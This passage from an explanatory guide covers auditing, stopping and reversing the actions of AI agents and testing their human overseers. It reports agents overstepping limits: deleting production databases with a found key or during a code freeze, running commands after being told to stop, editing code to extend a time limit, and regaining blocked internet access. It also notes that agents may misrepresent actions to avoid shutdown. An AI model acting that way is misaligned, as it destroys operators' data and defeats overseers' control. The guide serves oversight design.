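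Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. This problem or one other left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although every record looked complete.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record outside the harness, of all traffic to and from the model and of every process started and file changed. When they altered a set of new records, comparing the two records exposed 64 of the 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model's supplier had also stored copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and they matched the second record exactly. A company that rents its model may be able to use its supplier's copies in the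 same way. The tests covered only short coding tasks, but the alert agent's actions also pass through systems that can keep their own records.

The same reasoning applies to claims about approvals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves, under simplified assumptions, that an agent's own log can never confirm that all its actions followed a policy, because the log would look the same if the agent had also taken an action it didn't record. One violation is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

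Suppose the company claims that the agent disabled accounts in March only with an analyst's approval. The agent's log lists 95 disabled accounts, each with an approval, but the staff directory shows that the agent disabled 96. If the directory's approval log is complete and has no approval for the extra account, the claim is false. If the company has lost part of that log, the claim is what Zhao calls undecidable, and the auditor should report which record is missing.

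An approval should also come from a system outside the agent. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation for one such email, but the server that issues approvals had no record of an approval. Zhao counts this as a violation because the agent's software had written the only evidence that anyone agreed.

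### A reconstruction drill

A company can test its audit trail before it is needed by running a reconstruction drill. Someone picks past decisions at random and gives the records to a person who was not involved, such as an analyst from another team. That person has to work out who or what started the task, what information the agent had, which policy check allowed the action, who approved it and what happened next. A second person with full access to the company's systems checks the answers. The company then reports the share of decisions explained correctly and how long each took.

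A simple random sample of 50 decisions would contain about 47 or 48 closed alerts, two isolations and perhaps one request to disable an account. The company should therefore draw from each kind separately. The results might be:

| Kind of decision | Drawn | Explained correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed alert | 20 | 19 (95%) | 6 minutes |
| Isolated computer | 20 | 16 (80%) | 14 minutes |
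| Request to disable an account | 10 | 6 (60%) | 35 minutes |

About 94% of the month's decisions can be reconstructed when each kind is weighted by how often it occurs. The weakest records are those for disabled accounts, which this average obscures. In this example, the directory stores approvals under its own reference numbers, so the outsider has to match them to alerts by time. The samples are small, and six out of ten is compatible with a long-run rate from about 31% to 83%, but the company already knows from the drill what to repair.

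*Hearsay* measured something close to such a drill. Three AI models read the records of coding runs and had to name the fault the agent had been working on. They succeeded in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. Five people also read one record for each of 14 tasks, and a majority of them named the fault in 11 of the tasks.

Readers did much worse at noticing when Dai and colleagues had altered a record:

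| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

A person can therefore fluently explain a decision from a false record and still pass a drill that uses only the agent's own log. Whoever marks the answers should check them against systems the agent does not control.

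Zhao proposes a harder test, which nobody seems to have run yet. Testers would plant known violations, then delete some fields or whole records and re-seal the shortened log. They would score how often the auditor reaches the right verdict, correctly answers that the records cannot settle the question, or wrongly reports a violation. They would also time each check. Without credit for "cannot tell", the test would reward guessing.

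### Why log volume is a poor measure

The amount of data a company logs is an activity metric, and it may rise while the records become harder to use. The six agencies warn that an agent's long reasoning and large inputs produce very large logs. These are often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight, which makes meaningful information harder to find.

In an example from Passi and Singh, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, leaving a log of 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If each of the alert agent's 10,000 monthly decisions left a log that long, reading them all would take about 5,000 hours.

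Shortening a log can remove details that matter even when the result is right. In Passi and Singh's fieldwork, an agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its figures were within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. The record showed that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to the average. Similarly, an agent that handles alerts might close one correctly because it closes every alert from the same office.

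The company can keep the detail and show each reader only what they need. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests showing users the consequential steps and the current state, developers the full sequence of steps and errors, and auditors the policy versions, access rights, model versions and overrides. However, Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou note that logging can slow systems down, fill storage and gather sensitive data in one place, so they recommend recording more where the risk is higher. For the alert agent, that might mean full records for disabled accounts and for closed alerts about administrators, and shorter ones for unwanted software.

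### The state of logging standards

Standards for AI logs are close to completion. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common requirements and a shared information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that this standard had become a final draft and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment and vote. In late September, ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was under approval, according to Zhao. The European standard, which is meant to support the EU's AI Act, covers how to implement logging and how to choose which events to log based on risk, according to VDE, a German technical association.

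The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on records for agents specifically. A working group took over a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, in September 2026. A related IETF document summarises the minimum that the draft requires in an audit log:

- the agent's identity;
- the person or system it acts for;
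- the tool or resource;
- the requested action and whether the system allowed it;
- the time and a shared identifier;
- the security state or risk level at the time;
- any later correction or withdrawal of access.

This list would not be enough for a reconstruction drill because it leaves out the agent's inputs, the results of its tool calls and the version of the model. Zhao adds that the list does not require the details that determine an action's effect, so a log could show that an agent sent an email without showing to whom. A separate proposal to the IETF calls for evidence that makes omissions detectable and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. Even with a good standard, a company has to test whether its records contain what they should.

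### Replay and re-run

A good audit trail also lets an engineer repeat a decision. People use "reproduce" for several procedures that answer different questions:

| Procedure | Model's outputs | Tool results | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay** | From the record | From the record | What happened in this run? |
| **Re-run on recorded data** | New | From the record | Would the agent decide the same way on the same information? |
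| **Live re-run** | New | New | What would the agent do with this case today? |

The model makes no new choices during a replay, so a replay always ends in the original decision if the record is complete. This makes replays useful for finding incomplete records. If the company replays 100 past runs and seven of them stop early or end in a different action, the records of those seven are missing something. A successful replay does not show that the agent is reliable.

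A re-run shows how the agent might have decided, but it is harder to set up. The agent may look up something new the second time, such as the employee's holiday calendar, and the record will not contain an answer. The engineer can then query a saved copy of the database from that day, or count the run as one that left the recorded path. The tools must also be harmless copies, or re-running a decision to isolate a computer would cut off the real one again.

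### Why identical prompts give different actions

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities, a process called sampling. If the model gives "close" a probability of 60% and "isolate" 40%, the same alert will lead to different actions at different times. Developers can often turn sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token.

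Even then, small differences remain because computers round numbers after each step, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests at that moment can change the order of the model's calculations. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks and therefore everything it writes afterwards.

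In other cases, only the visible prompt is the same. The agent's context, meaning all the text the model receives, may include notes from earlier alerts. A tool may have changed, such as when a software update renames a field or reorders the results. The supplier may also have updated the model without changing its name. The company can ask for a fixed model version and log the version the supplier reports. It can also re-run the same set of old alerts every week, so that a sudden change in the results reveals an unannounced update.

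### Measuring agreement between runs

Re-run agreement is the share of pairs of runs on the same case that end in the same decision. Suppose the agent receives one alert five times, closes it four times and isolates the computer once. Five runs make ten pairs, and six of those pairs agree, so the re-run agreement is 60%. The company averages this over many alerts.

Average agreement can look high by chance when one decision is much more common than the others. The alert agent closes 95% of alerts, isolates in 4% of cases and asks to disable an account in 1%. An agent that ignored the alerts and chose at random in these proportions would agree with itself about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.04² + 0.01²). The company should therefore report agreement separately for alerts that originally led to an isolation or a request to disable an account.

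Agreement treats right and wrong decisions alike. When the right answers are known, a company can also calculate the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* runs, which researchers write as pass^k. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* each time and the runs are independent, this chance is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

Chance of success in all *k* runs = *p*^*k*

Suppose a backup sets off the same false alarm every night, and the agent correctly closes it 90% of the time. The chance that it does so eight nights in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so there is about a 57% chance that it will interrupt the backup at least once. Likewise, if the agent catches a certain kind of attack 90% of the time, an intruder who can try eight times has about a 57% chance of getting past it at least once, provided that nobody reacts to the failed attempts.

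An agent's average success rate is not enough to calculate this for a mixed set of cases, because some alerts are harder than others. Suppose engineers run the agent five times on each of 200 difficult past alerts whose right answers they know:

| Result over five runs | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 174 | 87% |
| Right three times, wrong twice | 20 | 10% |
| Wrong every time | 6 | 3% |

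The agent is right in 930 of 1,000 runs, or 93%. If every alert were equally hard, it would be right in all five runs on about 70% of alerts (0.93⁵). It is actually right in all five runs on 87%, because the errors are concentrated in 26 alerts. The company needs repeated runs on each alert to see this concentration. Those runs also show engineers which alerts to study.

### How consistent recent agents are

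Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two sets. One set had 165 general research tasks, and the other had 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a booking. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Their score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. With five runs, it works out as follows:

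| Successful runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The score is strict, since a single different result reduces it from 1 to 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents that could solve a task often solved it on some attempts but not others. The models were released over about 24 months and became much more accurate in that time, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. Overall reliability includes consistency, robustness and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

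Many models also gave different results when the same instruction was reworded, although most handled tool failures well. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions should therefore repeat its consistency tests, even if the meaning has not changed.

None of the tasks involved security alerts, and each set used only one agent design. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The results are a good reason to measure consistency, but they cannot show how consistent a particular alert agent is today.

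### Human analysts vary too

Demanding perfect consistency from an agent would be unfair if the analysts it replaced were also inconsistent. Two analysts may judge the same alert differently, and so may one analyst at different times. A company can measure this by mixing copies of old alerts, with names and dates changed, into the analysts' queue. If the analysts reach the same decision on 85% of the repeated alerts and the agent does so on 94%, the agent's inconsistency is a weak argument against using it.

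The agent's variation can still cause harm. An analyst who is unsure can ask a colleague, whereas the agent may act on its first answer. The agent also handles every alert, so a change in its behaviour after an update affects the whole company at once. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability matters more as people review less of the work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful if someone checks its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

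Some variation between runs is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. If the alert agent checks the travel calendar before the login history in one run and after it in the next, and closes the alert both times, nobody is worse off. Differences in its wording can be harmless too. But a different order makes records harder to compare, so a company that must show it followed a fixed procedure may still want to limit this variation.

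Variation in the agent's decisions is harmful when it changes who loses access or whether an intruder goes unnoticed. The company could still use it by having the agent judge each alert about an administrator's account three times and pass the alert to an analyst whenever the answers differ. This triples the agent's work on those alerts but directs the analyst to decisions that depended partly on chance.

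### Consistently wrong

High re-run agreement does not mean that an agent is right. In the example, the agent got six alerts wrong all five times. Those alerts would pass any consistency test, and a rule that sends split decisions to an analyst would not catch them.

Repeating a run removes chance errors but leaves those with a fixed cause, such as a log the agent never consults or an instruction to trust a certain office. This probably helps explain why the majority-vote design that Tsegai and colleagues tested still dismissed so many attack alerts. To find such errors, the company needs cases whose right answers it knows from a source other than the agent.

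A consistent error is usually easier to fix than a random one once someone finds it, because engineers can reproduce it at will and confirm that a change has removed it. Until someone finds it, the agent will make the same mistake every time a similar alert arrives.

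## Can a wrong action be stopped and undone in time?

By the time someone finds an error in the alert agent's work, the agent may have repeated it many times. How much harm this does depends on five steps, each of which the company can measure:

| Step | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | A warning about the wrong action reaches a person | Minutes from the first wrong action to the warning |
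| **Decide** | That person judges whether to stop the agent | Minutes from the warning to the decision |
| **Stop** | The agent and everything it started come to a halt | Minutes from the decision to the last action |
| **Reverse** | Staff restore what the agent changed | Minutes until everything works again; share of rollbacks that succeed in tests |
| **Prevent a repeat** | Engineers remove the cause | Share of similar cases in which the error returns |

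The first three measures add up to the intervention time, which runs from the first wrong action to the moment the agent stops.

### Which delay to shorten

Suppose a faulty update makes the alert agent isolate healthy computers at a rate of 30 a minute. An analyst notices after four minutes, takes three minutes to judge whether something is wrong, and needs one more minute to stop the agent.

Actions taken = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + decide + stop) = 30 × (4 + 3 + 1) = 240

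The company could reduce this number in several ways:

| Change | Minutes until the isolations stop | Computers isolated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 240 |
| Stop the agent in 30 seconds | 7.5 | 225 |
| Notice after two minutes | 6 | 180 |
| Pause the agent first, then judge | 5 | 150 |
| Slow the agent to 10 isolations a minute | 8 | 80 |
| Block isolations after 30 in a day | 1 | 30 |

A faster stop button helps least because stopping was already the shortest step. The daily limit helps most because it takes effect before anyone notices a problem, but only if the access system enforces it. For wrongly closed alerts, noticing the mistake sooner matters far more than speeding up the other steps, because if the company takes 30 days to discover a missed intrusion, deciding a few minutes faster makes little difference.

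Pausing the agent first often loses little work. If the alarm goes off ten times a month and nine of those alarms are false, the agent loses 27 minutes of work to false alarms, and the company avoids 90 wrong isolations when the alarm is real. The main risk is that an intruder could set off alarms deliberately to keep the agent paused.

The decision can also take much longer than three minutes. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced the activity to the agents but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert and after the break-in had happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an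 internal team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant those signs were.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because it has staff pause the activity when they are unsure. But an agent that takes 30 actions a minute could take 900 in that time.

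### When the damage takes seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds.

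Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether the provider could recover the data. In the meantime, he restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

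Several safeguards had been missing:

- **A narrow key.** Crane had created the key to manage web domains, but it could delete anything in the account. He writes that Railway offered no narrower keys. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but that the setup process did not make the choice clear.
- **An undo.** Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion. The API, which the agent used, allowed none.
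- **A backup that the customer could reach.** Crane's recent backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume. Railway had separate copies elsewhere, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable.

The agent's instructions did prohibit destructive commands that the user had not requested, but they did not stop it.

No overseer could have intervened within nine seconds. When an action does permanent damage faster than anyone can react, the only human check that can help is approval beforehand. The company can also remove the permission to take that action or delay its effect. Railway chose a delay, and since 1 May 2026, volumes deleted through the API have remained recoverable for 48 hours, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). People can now undo such a deletion if they notice it in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday evening, the 48 hours could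 run out before anyone returns to work.

Accounts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services conflict. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent change a system. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls the interruption brief and says it affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. It blames a misconfigured role, not AI. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* reports that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

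Both explanations could be true, since an agent can choose a drastic fix only if its permissions allow it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that this check had been missing.

An earlier case shows that declaring a ban on changes is not enough to stop an agent from making them. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, when nobody should change anything. This account relies on posts by Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent. If it is accurate, the freeze did not block the agent's access.

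### Stopping the whole agent

Ending the agent's main program may leave other parts of its work running. A complete stop covers four things:

- **The process.** Someone ends the running program and makes sure that no other software restarts it automatically.
- **Credentials.** Someone withdraws the agent's keys, including temporary ones that other services have already accepted.
- **Sub-agents.** Programs that the agent created may run on other machines and continue without it.
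- **Queued jobs.** Other systems may still carry out requests that the agent sent before it stopped.

OpenAI's guide for security leaders separates stopping an agent's work from withdrawing its authority. Ending a task may leave the agent's key valid at another service, and withdrawing the key does not halt work already under way. The guide advises withdrawing the narrowest authority that solves the problem. For example, the company could remove the alert agent's permission to isolate computers but let it continue to close alerts. That would be a mistake if an intruder controlled the agent, because he could use it to close alerts about himself. If several agents share a key, withdrawing it cuts off all of them.

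The company also needs a plan for the work left undone when someone stops the agent. The alert agent handles about 333 alerts a day, and the analysts used to handle about 133. Stopping it would leave about 200 alerts a day unread, so an analyst may hesitate to stop it unless her manager has decided in advance which alerts can wait.

Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window only gives the model another instruction. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. Passi and Singh recount that during tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024, the agent tried to edit the code to extend a time limit that its experiments had exceeded. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn, without giving a rate, that an agent may misrepresent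 its actions to avoid a shutdown. These examples don't show how often current models fail to comply, but they show that it can happen, so the stop control should work without the model's cooperation.

### A stop drill

A stop drill measures the intervention time before a real incident does. An engineer makes the agent misbehave in a test copy of the network, without warning the analyst on duty, and records what happens. The result might look like this:

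| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent isolates the first simulated computer |
| 14:04 | The analyst notices |
| 14:07 | The analyst decides to stop the agent |
| 14:08 | The agent's main process ends |
| 14:14 | The last of 90 queued isolations takes effect |
| 14:40 | The agent's temporary key expires |
| 15:05 | Analysts have reconnected 318 of the 330 computers |

The intervention time was 14 minutes, because the queued jobs kept isolating computers after the process ended. The analyst would probably report that she stopped the agent in eight minutes. The temporary key worked for another 26 minutes after the last isolation, so anyone who had stolen it could have kept using it.

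The company should also record whether the analyst was allowed to stop the agent without asking anyone, which steps she had to do by hand, and what work the agent left unfinished. OpenAI's guide recommends writing down who responds, how to stop unsafe work, and what must happen before the agent resumes. It also suggests drills in which an attacker has taken over one of the agent's tools, or the agent tries to send out sensitive data.

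Some drills should be held at night or at weekends, when fewer people are on duty. The company should report the slowest result as well as the median, since an intruder can choose when to attack. An announced drill can test the stop control but not how quickly people notice a problem.

### Which actions can be undone

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Three classes of reversibility are enough for most purposes:

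| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Staff can restore the earlier state with no lasting loss | Changing an alert's priority |
| **Reversible at a cost** | Staff can restore the earlier state, but the interruption or repair does some harm | Disabling the accountant's account on payday |
| **Irreversible** | Nobody can restore the earlier state | Deleting the only copy of a log |

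An action can become harder to undo as time passes. Reopening a wrongly closed alert after five minutes may prevent any harm, but after a week the intruder may have copied the company's files. The record for each kind of action should therefore state how long undoing it remains useful.

The company can then calculate how often the agent does something permanent without asking:

Unapproved irreversible share = irreversible actions taken without a person's prior approval ÷ all irreversible actions

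Suppose the company also lets the alert agent delete infected files and send suspicious ones to an outside scanning service. In one month it deletes 30 files that have no backup and sends out 20. Analysts approved all the deletions but none of the transfers, so the share of irreversible actions taken without approval is 20 ÷ 50 = 40%. If the company forgot that sent files cannot be recalled, it would count only the deletions and report 0%.

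Reading data can also have permanent consequences. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent reads customer records and drafts a message, which a person must approve before the agent sends it. By then the agent has already read the records, and it may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. The company therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

### Testing the undo

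An untested undo may not work. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system had failed, so the makers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI. Whatever caused the deletion, testing the backup might have revealed the problem earlier.

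The company can measure this as follows:

Rollback success rate = tested rollbacks that fully restore the earlier state within the target time ÷ all rollbacks tested

If the company disables 20 dummy accounts and tries to restore them, and 18 work fully again within 15 minutes, the success rate is 90%. With so few tests, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The company should report the rate for each kind of action separately and list the kinds it has never tested, because a high rate for accounts doesn't show that deleted files can be restored.

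The test has to include connected systems. After Crane restored the old backup, customers who had joined in the previous three months were missing from his database, but the payment system still listed and billed them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks. Restoring an old copy also removes every correct change people made since.

Staff need to practise the procedure too. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer could not recover data from a deleted volume by reattaching it. According to the reply, a volume is frozen during the 48 hours and attaching it does not work normally. The customer lost only development data, but a drill could have revealed the problem before any data was lost.

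### When the effect remains

Suppose an agent that manages a firewall opens a customer database to the internet by mistake, and an engineer restores the old rule 20 minutes later. The rollback counts as a success, but anyone who copied the database in those 20 minutes still has the customers' data. An intruder who created an account during that time can also get back in after the engineer restores the rule.

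After a security action is reversed, someone therefore has to find out what happened while it was in effect. For the firewall, an engineer would check the connection logs, look for new accounts and replace any passwords stored in the database. For an alert that the agent closed a week ago, an analyst has to investigate everything the intruder could have done since. The company could report the share of reversals followed by such a check. If it reverses 50 wrong security actions in a month but checks what happened in the meantime for only 20 of them, the share is 40%, and it does not know whether the other 30 caused lasting harm.

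### Does the error come back?

Recovering lost data does not fix the cause of the loss. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, shows that another customer lost a volume eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The thread does not establish whether an agent made the request, but in both cases the API had no way to undo a deletion. Railway added one only after the second loss became public.

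How engineers should check a correction depends on what they changed:

| Change | How the error can return | Check |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | The model does not always follow it | Re-run the original case and variations of it many times |
| **Permission** | The agent finds another route to the same effect | Attempt the action with each of the agent's tools and keys |
| **Model** | The new model makes the same error, or different ones | Re-run all past errors and a sample of cases the old model got right |

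The alert agent treated a search that timed out as a failed login check and asked to disable the accountant's account. Suppose engineers tell it to report failed searches, and the error falls from 18 of 20 runs to none. The true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The agent may also have learned to handle only the case in its new instruction, so the engineers should make other searches time out, such as the one for approved travel. They should also check that it still asks to disable accounts when an intruder has stolen a password.

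Blocking one route may achieve little if the agent can find another. On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding the internal service that its agents had used to reach the internet, and withdrew the keys they had obtained. That same day, the agents used a different method to regain internet access through the same service. These agents were unusually persistent and ran with reduced safeguards, so an ordinary business agent is less likely to do this. But the case is a good reason to test whether an agent can still produce the forbidden effect by any method, not only the one it used last time.

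Railway has also blocked AI agents from running one of its file-deletion commands. This is stronger than an instruction, but it covers only that command. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API, so a company that relies on such a block should also test direct API requests.

Engineers should turn each corrected error into a permanent test and repeat it whenever the instructions, tools or model change. The company should also track how often the error recurs in real use. If searches time out 200 times in the month after the correction and the agent wrongly asks to disable an account in four of those cases, the recurrence rate is 2%.

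## How can overseers be tested?

Someone has to notice an agent's mistake before anyone can stop the agent or undo its work. The easiest figures to collect about overseers are their approval rate (the share of an agent's requests they approve) and their override rate (the share of its decisions they reject or reverse), but neither shows whether they notice mistakes.

### Why approval and override rates mislead

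Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 99% | 10 |
| Approves everything without looking | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects 10 requests at random | 99% | Usually 0 |

The perfect reviewer and the one who never looks have approval rates only one percentage point apart. The reviewer who rejects requests at random has the same approval rate as the perfect one.

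Override rates are just as ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers may have caught every error. If it was wrong in 20%, they accepted at least three-quarters of its errors. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. When analysts override an agent less often after an update, the agent may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking.

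The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends keeping a log of overrides and the reasons for them. A second analyst can then check how many of the rejected requests were correct. But the log omits wrong requests that everyone approved. To count those, the company needs cases whose right answers it already knows.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

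A seeded-error test places known errors among an agent's real or simulated outputs to see whether overseers catch them. Suppose the company wants to test the analysts who approve the alert agent's requests to disable accounts. Over four months, it adds 40 wrong requests and 40 correct ones to the 400 real requests.

1. Choose errors that matter. The company starts with mistakes the agent has made before and those that would do the most harm. A request might rely on a search that timed out, confuse two employees with similar names, or lock out an administrator during an attack. Two experienced analysts who are not taking the test confirm that each request is wrong and that the available records show it.
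2. Place them among ordinary work. The test requests arrive in the normal queue at unpredictable times, in the agent's usual format. Any log an analyst might open has to contain matching entries.
3. Keep them from taking real effect. The requests name dummy accounts, and software discards any approval. Engineers check this before the test begins. Someone on duty also knows which requests are fake, in case an analyst starts to investigate an attack that never happened.
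4. Record the response. This includes the decision, the time it took, the records the analyst opened and any correction she made.
5. Debrief the analyst. She learns which requests were tests and sees the evidence she missed. The company also removes the test cases from its statistics and from any data its engineers use to improve the agent.

ICO suggests something similar, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

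### The precedent in airport baggage screening

Airports have long tested their security staff with fake threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image, in case it also contains a real threat. The EDPS suggests this technique, called threat image projection, as a model for keeping the overseers of automated decisions alert.

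Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many false images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year.

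A formula that fitted the airport's data well, called Spearman–Brown, shows how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

New reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

If the company divides its 40 seeded errors among four analysts, each sees 10, a tenth of the 100 that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport. The formula gives a reliability of 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.19, for each analyst's test. Analysts may differ more or less from one another than screeners do, but the company clearly should not use this test to rank them.

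Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on false images also found more of the real items. On average, screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the false ones. Overseers who catch 90% of seeded errors may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones, so the scores are more useful for comparing groups or periods than for estimating how many real errors overseers catch.

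The study covers one airport, and finding a knife in an X-ray image is quite different from judging whether a login is suspicious. A company would need its own evidence that the test predicts real performance. It could, for example, check whether teams with higher scores miss fewer of the real errors found later.

The false images are also meant to counter people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added displays that each contained a T and then showed the students where it was. The students seem to have improved because Ts appeared more common, not only because of the feedback.

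A seeded-error test can therefore improve the performance it is meant to measure. Ten per cent of the agent's real requests are wrong, but adding the test cases raises the share to 80 out of 480, or about 17%. The analysts may be more alert during the test than afterwards. The company can reduce this effect by spreading the test over a longer period, or keep the benefit by running the test permanently.

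### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

An overseer's decision can have four outcomes:

| | Agent's action was wrong | Agent's action was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer rejects it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Overseer approves it** | Miss | Correct approval |

Hit rate = wrong actions rejected ÷ all wrong actions

False-alarm rate = right actions rejected ÷ all right actions

If the analysts reject 24 of the 40 wrong test requests and 4 of the 40 correct ones, their hit rate is 60% and their false-alarm rate is 10%. Both rates are needed, because an analyst could get a 100% hit rate by rejecting every request or a 0% false-alarm rate by approving every request.

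Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two rates to separate how well people can tell right from wrong actions from how inclined they are to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The first step is to convert each rate into a *z*-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% has a *z*-score of 0, 60% has about 0.25 and 10% has about −1.28. Then:

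Sensitivity (*d′*) = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

Bias (*c*) = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51

A sensitivity of 0 means that the analysts reject right and wrong requests equally often, so their decisions are no better than guesses. A positive bias means that they lean towards approval, and a negative one that they lean towards rejection. Three teams show why the distinction is useful:

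| Team | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
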